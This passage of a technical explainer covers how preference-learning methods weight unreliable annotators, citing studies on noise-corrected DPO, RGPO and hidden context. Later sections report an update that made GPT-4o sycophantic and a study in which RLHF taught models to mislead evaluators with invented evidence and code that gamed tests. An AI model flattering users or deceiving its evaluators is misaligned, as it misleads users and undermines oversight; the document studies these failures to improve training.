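Suppose τ is 0.1, and training has tripled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. Then Δ is 0.1 × (log 3 − log 0.5) = 0.18, and the comparison still pushes with a strength of 0.46. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this built-in strength factor.

### A weight is a learning rate for one example

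An example weight multiplies the loss of one comparison, and therefore its gradient too. In simple gradient descent, each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as halving the learning rate for that comparison alone. This learning rate sets the step size for the model's parameters, whereas the learning rate in the Bristol method is used to update the estimate of C.

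Most language model training uses Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the recent size of its gradients. If a developer halves every reliability weight, the gradients and this measure both halve, so the steps hardly change. Weights of 0.9 and 0.6 for two groups of annotators therefore have almost the same effect as weights of 1.5 and 1. A batch of examples with unusually low weights still produces a smaller step, because the running measure mostly reflects earlier batches.

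A weight changes the size of a comparison's effect on training without changing its direction. If a comparison has one label with a weight of 0.1, training still pushes Δ to be as large as possible, only more slowly. The weight affects the final gap when something else limits that increase. For example, if two annotators with weights of 0.9 and 0.3 disagree about the same pair of answers, the effects of their labels balance when the model gives the first annotator's choice a probability of 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10 points.

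### A soft label sets a finite target

Suppose five annotators compare two answers and vote 3 to 2. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the model gets the same target as it would from a unanimous vote. A soft label keeps the split by setting a target probability of 0.6:

loss = −0.6 × log σ(Δ) − 0.4 × log(1 − σ(Δ)).

The push is now 0.6 − σ(Δ), which is zero when the gap Δ is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the gap is already larger than that, the comparison pushes it back down. The push reaches zero at a gap of 1.39 for a target of 0.8 and at 2.94 for a target of 0.95. A unanimous vote sets a target of 1, which no finite gap can reach. Training on the five votes separately, with equal weights, would set the same target of 0.6.

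Whether 0.6 is the right target depends on why the annotators disagreed. If 60% of people really prefer the first answer, 0.6 makes sense. If one answer is objectively better and each annotator has C = 0.8, a 3 to 2 vote makes the majority's choice 80% likely to be right, so 0.8 would be a better target.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Many comparisons have only one label. A developer who thinks 20% of labels are wrong can give every label a target of 0.8 instead of 1. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that this makes the model's preferences systematically too weak, and introduced a noise-corrected loss for preference data:

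corrected loss = [C × loss for the label − (1 − C) × loss for the opposite label] / (2C − 1).

For example, suppose C = 0.8 and the truly better answer scores 1 point higher. The ordinary loss would be 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one. The corrected loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a wrong one. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with a perfect annotator's label.

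The next table compares the push from a single label under each method, with C = 0.8. A negative number means the label lowers the gap.

| Current gap (Δ) | Ordinary loss | Example weight of 0.5 | Soft label of 0.8 | Noise-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

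When labels are unreliable, the corrected loss makes larger updates to the model than the ordinary loss does, because some of the labels on similar comparisons will be wrong and will partly cancel the correct ones. The larger updates make the net effect as strong as it would be with perfect labels. As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, they also move the model further in the wrong direction whenever a label is wrong.

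The soft label's bias is easiest to see when careful annotators disagree. If 70% of them would prefer answer A, but mistakes flip 20% of all labels, A will win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the recorded comparisons.

| Method | Preference for A after training | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 62% | 0.49 |
| Soft label of 0.8 | 57% | 0.29 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 70% | 0.85 |

The wrong labels had already reduced A's lead, and the soft label reduces it again for the same errors. All three methods still rank A first, so the bias matters mainly when the size of the lead matters. In DPO, for example, the language model stays closer to its starting point when the lead is smaller.

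The correction makes the results noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that reaching a given quality takes roughly 1/(2C − 1)² times as many comparisons as it would with perfect labels. The factor is 1.6 at C = 0.9, 2.8 at C = 0.8, 25 at C = 0.6 and 100 at C = 0.55. This estimate comes from an upper bound on the error that they derived for a simplified kind of language model, so it is only a rough guide.

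The researchers tested the loss on a model that writes positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the preferences at random and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table shows the average reward at the end of training. For comparison, training on clean data reached 0.99.

| Loss | DPO | Separate reward model |
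|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Soft label | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noise-corrected | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Soft labels helped the reward model but hurt DPO. The corrected loss did best for both, and with DPO it matched training on clean data without needing 25 times as many comparisons. The task was probably easy enough that a noisy estimate of the right direction sufficed.

The researchers assumed an error rate of 10% on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. The corrected loss improved the win rate of Llama-2-7b by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for soft labels.

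Chowdhury and colleagues treat the error rate as known and the same for all labels, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. The formula would also work with a separate C for each annotator. It automatically reverses the labels of anyone with C below 0.5, but fails at exactly 0.5 because it divides by zero.

Weights are still useful after each annotator's labels have been corrected. If the right answer is fixed, the variance of the corrected push is C(1 − C)/(2C − 1)², which is 0.14 for an annotator with C = 0.9 and 6 for one with C = 0.6. Both annotators' labels push correctly on average, but the second's have about 43 times the variance. A developer who weights by precision, the inverse of variance, would therefore give the second annotator's corrected loss about 1/43 the weight of the first's.

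### The rationality coefficient is not a fixed weight

An annotator with rationality coefficient β picks the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), so mistakes are more common when the answers are close. Putting this into the loss gives

push on Δ = β × (1 − σ(βΔ)).

The coefficient appears twice, so it multiplies the push and also changes how quickly the push fades as the gap grows.

| Current gap (Δ) | Push from an annotator with β = 0.5 | Push from an annotator with β = 2 |
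|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

When two answers have equal scores, a label from the more consistent annotator (β = 2) produces a gradient four times as large as one from the less consistent annotator (β = 0.5). When the scores differ by 3 points and both annotators pick the better answer, the β = 2 annotator's label produces a gradient only about an eighteenth as large as the other's. The model's predicted probability that the β = 2 annotator picks the better answer is already close to 1, so that choice adds almost no information. The β = 0.5 annotator has a predicted 18% chance of picking the worse answer, so a correct choice is still some evidence that the gap should be larger.

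We can learn only the ratios between people's coefficients from comparisons. If we double everyone's β and halve all the scores, every βΔ stays the same, and so does the probability of every choice. Two annotators with β values of 0.5 and 2 are therefore indistinguishable from two with values of 1 and 4. Liu and colleagues note a similar limit on the scores, since we can identify only the differences between them.

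Developers can fix the scale by setting the average β to 1, but this choice affects later training. The language model is usually trained to maximize its score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point, and doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving that penalty. Developers who change the scale of β therefore also have to retune the penalty.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) connects the joint estimation of rewards and reliability to matrix sensing, the problem of recovering a table of numbers from indirect measurements. We can picture a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each comparison, where each entry is the annotator's β times the comparison's Δ. Each row is then a multiple of every other row, so a small part of the table can be enough to work out much of the rest.

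### What happens if β is wrong?

Many reward-learning systems set β to 1 or another default. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested the consequences in small grid worlds, where a robot had to infer which colours of square a person liked. The robot considered 1,000 possible reward functions and calculated the probability of each from five pieces of feedback, which could be demonstrations, comparisons of two routes, or decisions about when to stop the robot.

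To estimate β, the researchers first gave the simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. Because these rewards had a known scale, the robot could estimate β itself instead of only ratios. With very noisy feedback, this calibrated robot did much better than one with β fixed at 1, and about as well as one given the true value.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly chooses a route that is 2 points worse than the alternative. If the robot assumes β = 0.5, this choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward function, so the mistake isn't strong evidence against that function. If the robot assumes β = 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, and the mistake nearly rules out the true reward function.

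Underestimating β makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be. Ghosal and colleagues proved that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is always among the best explanations of their choices, whatever β the robot assumes. Other reward functions may explain the choices equally well, though. At β = 0 they all do, so the robot learns nothing.

They therefore advise erring on the low side, whereas Griffith and colleagues recommended the closest possible overestimate of C for Advise. The amount of feedback probably explains much of the difference, because the Advise trainer labelled half of all moves, while the grid-world robot received only five pieces of feedback.

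Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β to their demonstrations helped when people focused too much on immediate rewards or on the most intense moments of an experience. It didn't help when people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For optimists and pessimists, the best-fitting β changed a lot from one reward function to another, so the fitted β often didn't suit the reward the robot had to learn. Even where fitting β helped, a robot with a perfect model of the bias often did far better.

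The assumed β also affects which kind of feedback the robot requests. When people were equally rational in all kinds of feedback, demonstrations gave the most information at high β and comparisons at low β. A very erratic person can demonstrate almost anything, including many routes that reveal little about the reward, but a comparison limits them to two well-chosen options. A robot that overestimates β for demonstrations may therefore keep requesting them when comparisons would be more useful.

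The researchers then tried this with seven people, who controlled a robot on slippery ground. Demonstrations were deliberately difficult and comparisons easy. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was especially large when the robot could choose what to ask for.

These results come from a very small study, and the calibration would be hard to copy because it requires people to judge behaviour by a reward function that someone else gives them. That may work for the colours of squares, but it is less clear how to do it for the quality of a chatbot's answers.

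### Letting β vary

A person may judge answers about cooking consistently and answers about tax law erratically. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) therefore lets rationality depend on contextual information. The method alternates between improving the reward model and improving the model of rationality, much like expectation-maximisation. It also calculates confidence bounds for the rewards, so a system can generate several answers and pick the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. This avoids choosing an answer whose estimate is high only because it is very uncertain.

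*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving each comparison its own β, based on how reliable the feedback is likely to be. The paper describes this as reweighting the observations, but a lower β also lets a comparison keep pushing when the gap is large, as the formula for the push shows. With an ordinary weight, the comparison would have almost no influence at such gaps.

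Some evidence supports these more flexible versions. Ghafouri and colleagues modelled the inconsistency of PluriHarms annotators statistically and found that the theme of the prompts accounted for more of the variation than the annotator did. A single weight per annotator would then be too high on some themes and too low on others.

### RGPO

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) test Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) with real annotators in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. RGPO combines estimated labels with example weights. It first applies Dawid and Skene's procedure to three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. It then discards the comparisons whose most probable label is a tie.

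Each annotator's reliability is the average of their estimated accuracy on the three labels. RGPO uses it to calculate the weight of each remaining comparison:

1. Leave out the annotators who voted for a tie, and find the share of the total reliability on each side.
2. Calculate the entropy of the two shares, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote, and subtract it from 1. Call the result s.
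3. Set the weight to (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2, where tanh is an S-shaped function and λ is a scaling coefficient, normally 1.

The weight then multiplies the comparison's loss. The table shows the results for five equally reliable annotators.

| Vote | s | Weight with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 0.88 |

A unanimous comparison therefore counts only about 1.7 times as much as one with a 3 to 2 vote. The weight also measures agreement more than reliability. Five poor annotators who agree get the same weight, 0.88, as five excellent ones who agree, because the first step uses only each annotator's share of the total.

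Huang and colleagues trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MultiPref and part of HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them experts, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 comparisons. They added RGPO to DPO and to two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and compared each with a version that gave every vote equal weight.

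The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for length. Before this training, the win rates were 30.3% for Llama and 49.1% for Qwen.

| Dataset and method | Llama, equal votes | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, equal votes | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 | 63.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
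| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 | 42.9 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 | 31.8 | 44.3 | 46.4 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 | 40.3 | 31.0 | 38.5 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 | 38.8 | 47.6 | 48.2 |

There were 36 comparisons, including those using uncorrected win rates and a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. RGPO scored higher in 32 and lower in 4, and all 4 were with Qwen. The researchers marked 15 of the improvements as statistically significant, 10 of them with SimPO.

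Some of RGPO's largest gains with SimPO only made a bad result less bad. On HelpSteer2, SimPO with equal votes cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. Adding RGPO raised it to 26.1%, still well below its win rate before this training. All three methods also left Qwen below its starting point in the table above when trained on HelpSteer2, with or without RGPO.

An ablation (removing one part of a method at a time) with Llama, DPO and MultiPref suggests that the weights contributed less than the new labels.

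| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Weights only, no reliability estimation | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Estimated labels only, no weights | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Weighting by agreement, without estimating anyone's reliability, did about as well as plain DPO. Adding the weights to the estimated labels raised the scores by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so 1.2 points equals six answers. The listed settings include only one random seed, so these figures probably don't show how much results vary between training runs.

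Using the estimated labels also reduced the amount of training data. On MultiPref, RGPO classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for equal voting, and dropped them. This left 7,424 comparisons for training instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. Each pass through the data also took about 19% less time. Huang and colleagues credit RGPO with more efficient training for this reason, but the smaller dataset is enough to explain the difference.

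Removing ambiguous comparisons may account for much of RGPO's benefit. The researchers tested a simpler filter, which removed labels that annotators had marked as unconfident or guesses. On Arena-Hard, it scored 1.5 points higher than plain DPO and 1.4 lower than RGPO, but it removed only 4% of the individual labels. A better test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, for example those with the closest votes.

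Changing the scaling coefficient gave mixed results. λ = 3 gave the best AlpacaEval 2 result, 39.1% after length correction, even though it counts a unanimous comparison only 1.3 times as much as one with a 3 to 2 vote. Values between 1 and 3 did worse than either 1 or 3, and λ = 1 was best on Arena-Hard. Using s itself as the weight, which counts a unanimous comparison about 34 times as much as a 3 to 2 one, gave 35.5%. This is no better than plain DPO and 2 points worse than using the estimated labels without weights. Strong weights may lose too much of the data, since they give almost no weight to comparisons with a close vote.

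The reliability estimates can also be inaccurate for annotators who have labelled few comparisons. On MultiPref, most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few scored below 0.4, and Huang and colleagues found that most of these people had labelled very few comparisons. Shrinkage addresses this problem, but RGPO doesn't use it.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated the first label in every list as coming from one annotator, the second from another, and so on. The estimated reliabilities of the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and the positions also differed in how generous their scores were. These differences suggest that the order isn't random, but they don't show that some people are more reliable than others. If a dataset added extra annotators only when the first ones disagreed, for example, the later positions would contain harder comparisons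 and look less reliable. The improvements on HelpSteer2 are therefore not good evidence that it helps to know who is reliable.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Developers also have to weight whole sources of reward against each other. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

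OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the models' behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that all these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

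An extra signal can change what a model learns even if the original signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, the honest answer still leads by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used.

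Estimating each user's reliability from agreement with other users wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. If most people give a thumbs-up to an agreeable answer, they will agree with each other and look reliable. Their ratings may accurately record what they liked at that moment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

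OpenAI's tests before release had partly the same weakness. Its trials with a small number of users also relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and the results looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the model because users had reacted well.

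## When do reliability estimates mislead?

The methods described so far assume that each question has one right answer, and that either the other annotators or the agent's own reward usually indicates it. If either assumption is false, more labels make the estimate of C look more certain without correcting the error.

### A minority that sincerely disagrees

Suppose ten annotators compare detailed answers with brief ones, and seven always prefer the detailed answer while three always prefer the brief one. A method that gives each annotator a single reliability estimate, C, and starts from the votes will first estimate a 0.7 probability that the detailed answer is right. It therefore gives each annotator in the majority a C of 0.7 and each in the minority a C of 0.3.

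In the next round, each of the seven votes for the detailed answer multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3. Each of the three votes against it does the same, because the method now counts those votes in reverse. The odds become (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, and the estimates of C move almost to 1 and 0. If the method had kept C at 0.7 for everyone, the three votes would have cancelled three of the seven, and the odds would have been about 30 to 1.

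More comparisons of this kind would not help, since the minority would keep disagreeing.

The effect is milder in most real groups because their members agree about some things. Suppose everyone picks the answer they prefer 90% of the time. The table shows what happens to a minority member when the method measures them against the majority's preference.

| Comparisons on which the two groups want opposite answers | Minority member's C | Log-odds weight |
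|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.26 | −1.05 |
| 100% | 0.10 | −2.20 |

The method reverses the minority's votes only if the groups disagree on more than half of the comparisons. But even if they disagree on only 20%, the minority's votes lose more than half their weight, including on the rest, where the minority is as accurate as everyone else. If they disagree on 80%, the method reverses the minority's votes even on comparisons where both groups want the same answer.

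Huang and colleagues anticipate this objection to RGPO. They write that the "true preference" it estimates is a statistical summary of conflicting annotations and isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer. This is a reasonable defence if a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer and the developer only wants to know which answer most people prefer. In the example, the summary gives the same result as a plain vote.

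It turns a 70% majority into near certainty, so it is a poor summary of how strongly the group prefers that answer. RGPO's weights would carry some of this exaggeration into training. If its reliability scores were 0.9 for the seven in the majority and 0.1 for the other three, their split vote would get a weight of 0.81, close to the 0.88 for a unanimous vote. With equal scores, the split vote would get 0.56. The defence also fails if a company uses the scores to decide whom to retrain or dismiss, since a low score may only mean that someone has unusual taste.

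Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators may also disagree because they understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can answer consistently, so repeating questions won't reveal the problem. Personalising the model may make sense if people want different things, but the developer should rewrite the instructions if people read them differently.

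### Hidden context and the Borda count

Training a reward model on everyone's choices without estimating reliability doesn't avoid the problem, because the model still has to combine conflicting preferences into one score per answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had. They proved that with unlimited data, and with every pair of answers compared equally often, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. This ranking corresponds to a well-known voting rule.

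Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score although most people prefer A to B. This result may be defensible, since B is everyone's first or second choice. But without C in the dataset, A would have scored highest, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer included.

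It also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6.

The Borda count also does not measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to the few who need the money.

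Suppose that when the chatbot mentions the grant, 80% of users lose 1 point and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20. Mentioning it is then worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points on average. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4, and mentioning the grant would be a mistake. But if people always choose what they prefer, 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

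Ordinary preference learning does work when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as accidental slips roughly do. It then ranks answers by their average benefit. Giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always an improvement, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Learning a distribution of scores

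Their remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation s for every answer, and calculates

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ of A − μ of B) / √(s² of A + s² of B)),

where Φ, like σ, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores. A wide range means that people's judgments of the answer vary with something the model can't see. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, this range doesn't shrink to zero as the data grows.

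The researchers tested DPL on Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot comparisons. In half of it, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers didn't tell the reward models which instruction applied to each comparison. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

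| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judging by low scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row judges each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. This rule penalises answers that are very helpful but harmful, because their scores span a wide range. Without it, DPL handled jailbreaks worse than the ordinary model.

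DPL also detected that the data mixed two goals. Observable features of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This detection works even with the many datasets that don't identify their annotators.

However, detecting a disagreement doesn't resolve it. The cautious rule works for jailbreaks because it makes sense to avoid an answer that scores very badly on one of the two goals. In the Pell Grant example, the rule would make things worse. Scores for mentioning the grant range widely, down to −1, so a cautious chatbot would leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also encourage developers to examine answers with wide score ranges for themselves, which seems the safer use of the method.

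### Mistakes that everyone makes

Annotators can also agree on something false. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for errors in answers from several language models. The models had hidden instructions to answer in a normal, cautious or assertive style. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with factual errors, excluding refusals.

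| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found that these answers were the least accurate. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they missed about nine in ten of the errors in assertive answers.

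The workers don't seem to have been careless. The instructions asked them to look facts up, and in a similar experiment in the same study, workers passed more than 97% of the attention checks and agreed fairly well about factual errors. The researchers acknowledge that their labels aren't a perfect standard, but the gap is large.

A method that relies on agreement would get the reliabilities backwards here. Suppose three typical workers all flag the same 2.2% of the assertive answers, and a careful fourth worker flags all 24.6% that should be flagged. The careful worker disagrees with the others on 22.4% of the answers. Measured against the majority, the careful worker has a C of about 0.78 and the other three have a C of 1, when the true values are the reverse.

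Overall quality ratings have similar weaknesses. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals did. Annotators also preferred longer answers, until repetition became a problem. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were strongly correlated (0.68), although this might be because good answers sound more assertive.

### Training that exploits shared mistakes

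If a reward model learns these mistakes, further training can exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two fairly small models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer and 10 minutes to judge a program.

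The researchers rewarded the first model using either people's judgments of similar arguments or general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the second model for passing two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
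|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The question-answering model produced more convincing false evidence, including invented statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

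Most evaluators got worse, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Lack of effort is also an unlikely explanation, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before. A bonus for correct judgments didn't prevent the problem.

The programming results show clear signs that evaluators shared errors. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their mistakes were independent given the right answer, two evaluators' judgments would have a correlation of about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24 with each other, but the actual correlation was 0.63. Estimating reliability from that agreement, while assuming independence, would put each evaluator's correlation with correctness at √0.63 ≈ 0.79, far above the actual 0.49.

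Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward was probably responsible. The size of the effect is less clear for today's much stronger models, or for evaluators with more time.

Preferring flattery is probably another shared mistake. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Sharma and others that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links such preference data to a bias in the reward, and that bias to a change in the model's behaviour.

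Using a language model as an extra annotator might not reveal a human annotator's mistake. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may have learned to treat a human challenge as a sign that their first answer was wrong, though the researchers could not examine the models' internals to confirm this. If a model gives in whenever a person disagrees, its later agreement isn't independent evidence that the person was right.

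### Checks from outside the group

The best way to correct for errors that annotators share is to have another source, such as experts, check a sample of the answers. A developer can then estimate how often the whole crowd is wrong about a certain kind of answer. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, when the crowd found no factual error in an assertive answer, the answer still had at least a 23% chance of containing one, compared with about 6% for a cautious answer. The developer could use these probabilities in the reward model instead of treating the crowd's judgment as certain.

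Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-paid annotators, or several annotators with careful aggregation. Training could help if it teaches people to check for errors they would otherwise miss. Aggregation can only help if at least some annotators notice the error and the method doesn't rate them as less reliable for disagreeing.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believe happened. For example, a person may praise a robot for grasping a ball when it only appeared to. An ordinary method would learn that appearing to grasp the ball is good. A method that accounts for what the person saw and believed could learn that the person values grasping, without rewarding the appearance of it.

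In theory, a system that models evaluators' beliefs can recover what they value, up to an ambiguity that depends on those beliefs. For instance, if evaluators never consider some aspect of the behaviour, the system can't learn from their feedback how much they care about it. The system also needs an accurate model of their beliefs, which may be as hard to get as the right answers.

### Reliability that varies by topic

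Suppose a chemist judges 95% of chemistry answers correctly and guesses on everything else. If half the questions are about chemistry, her overall C is 0.725. Now she disagrees with two generalists about a chemistry answer, and each of them has a C of 0.75 on every topic.

With her overall C, the odds that she is right are 2.6/(3 × 3), a probability of about 23%, so the system sides with the generalists. With her C for chemistry, the odds are 19/9, a probability of about 68%, so using the overall average makes the system reject her judgment on the one topic where it should follow it.

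The obvious solution is to estimate a separate C for each topic, but this requires many more labels. With 200 test questions, the estimate for someone with C = 0.8 is typically off by about 3 percentage points. If the questions cover ten topics equally, each topic gets 20 of them and the typical error rises to 9 points. Keeping the error at 3 points would take 2,000 questions per person.

Splitting the labels by topic would also create many more of the unstable scores that RGPO gave to people with few labels.

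Shrinking each topic estimate towards that person's own average can reduce the error from estimating topics separately. If reliability typically varies by 15 percentage points between topics, an estimate from 20 questions should get about 74% of the weight, and the person's average should get the rest. If it varies by only 3 points, the topic estimate should get about 10%, and separating the topics has little benefit.

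### Reliability that changes over time

Annotators also get tired, learn, or change their standards. A system can follow these changes with a decay factor, applied here at each new test question. The table compares three decay factors. The middle column shows the typical error in the estimate for an annotator whose C stays at 0.8. The last column shows how many test questions it takes for the estimate to fall below 0.6 after an annotator with C = 0.9 starts guessing.

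| Decay factor | Typical error | Questions needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 points | about 13 |
| 0.98 | 4 points | about 69 |
| 0.995 | 2 points | about 277 |

If one task in twenty is a test question, a person must complete almost 1,400 tasks to answer 69 test questions. A separate estimate for each of ten topics would take about ten times as long to reflect a change in reliability. A developer might therefore use a slow decay in general and test people more often after the instructions or the type of question change.

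An annotator's reliability can also change because the model being judged has changed. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators judged 69% of the original model's programs correctly, but only 54% of the trained model's. The log-odds weights for these values of C are 0.79 and 0.17, so the old estimate would give each judgment more than four times the correct weight. In one of the question-answering experiments, C fell from 0.57 to 0.42, so the old estimate would give judgments a positive weight when it should be negative. Test questions should therefore include recent outputs from the model in training.

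### When the reward function is wrong

A badly designed reward can make an agent distrust competent trainers, but how far this goes depends on which moves they label.

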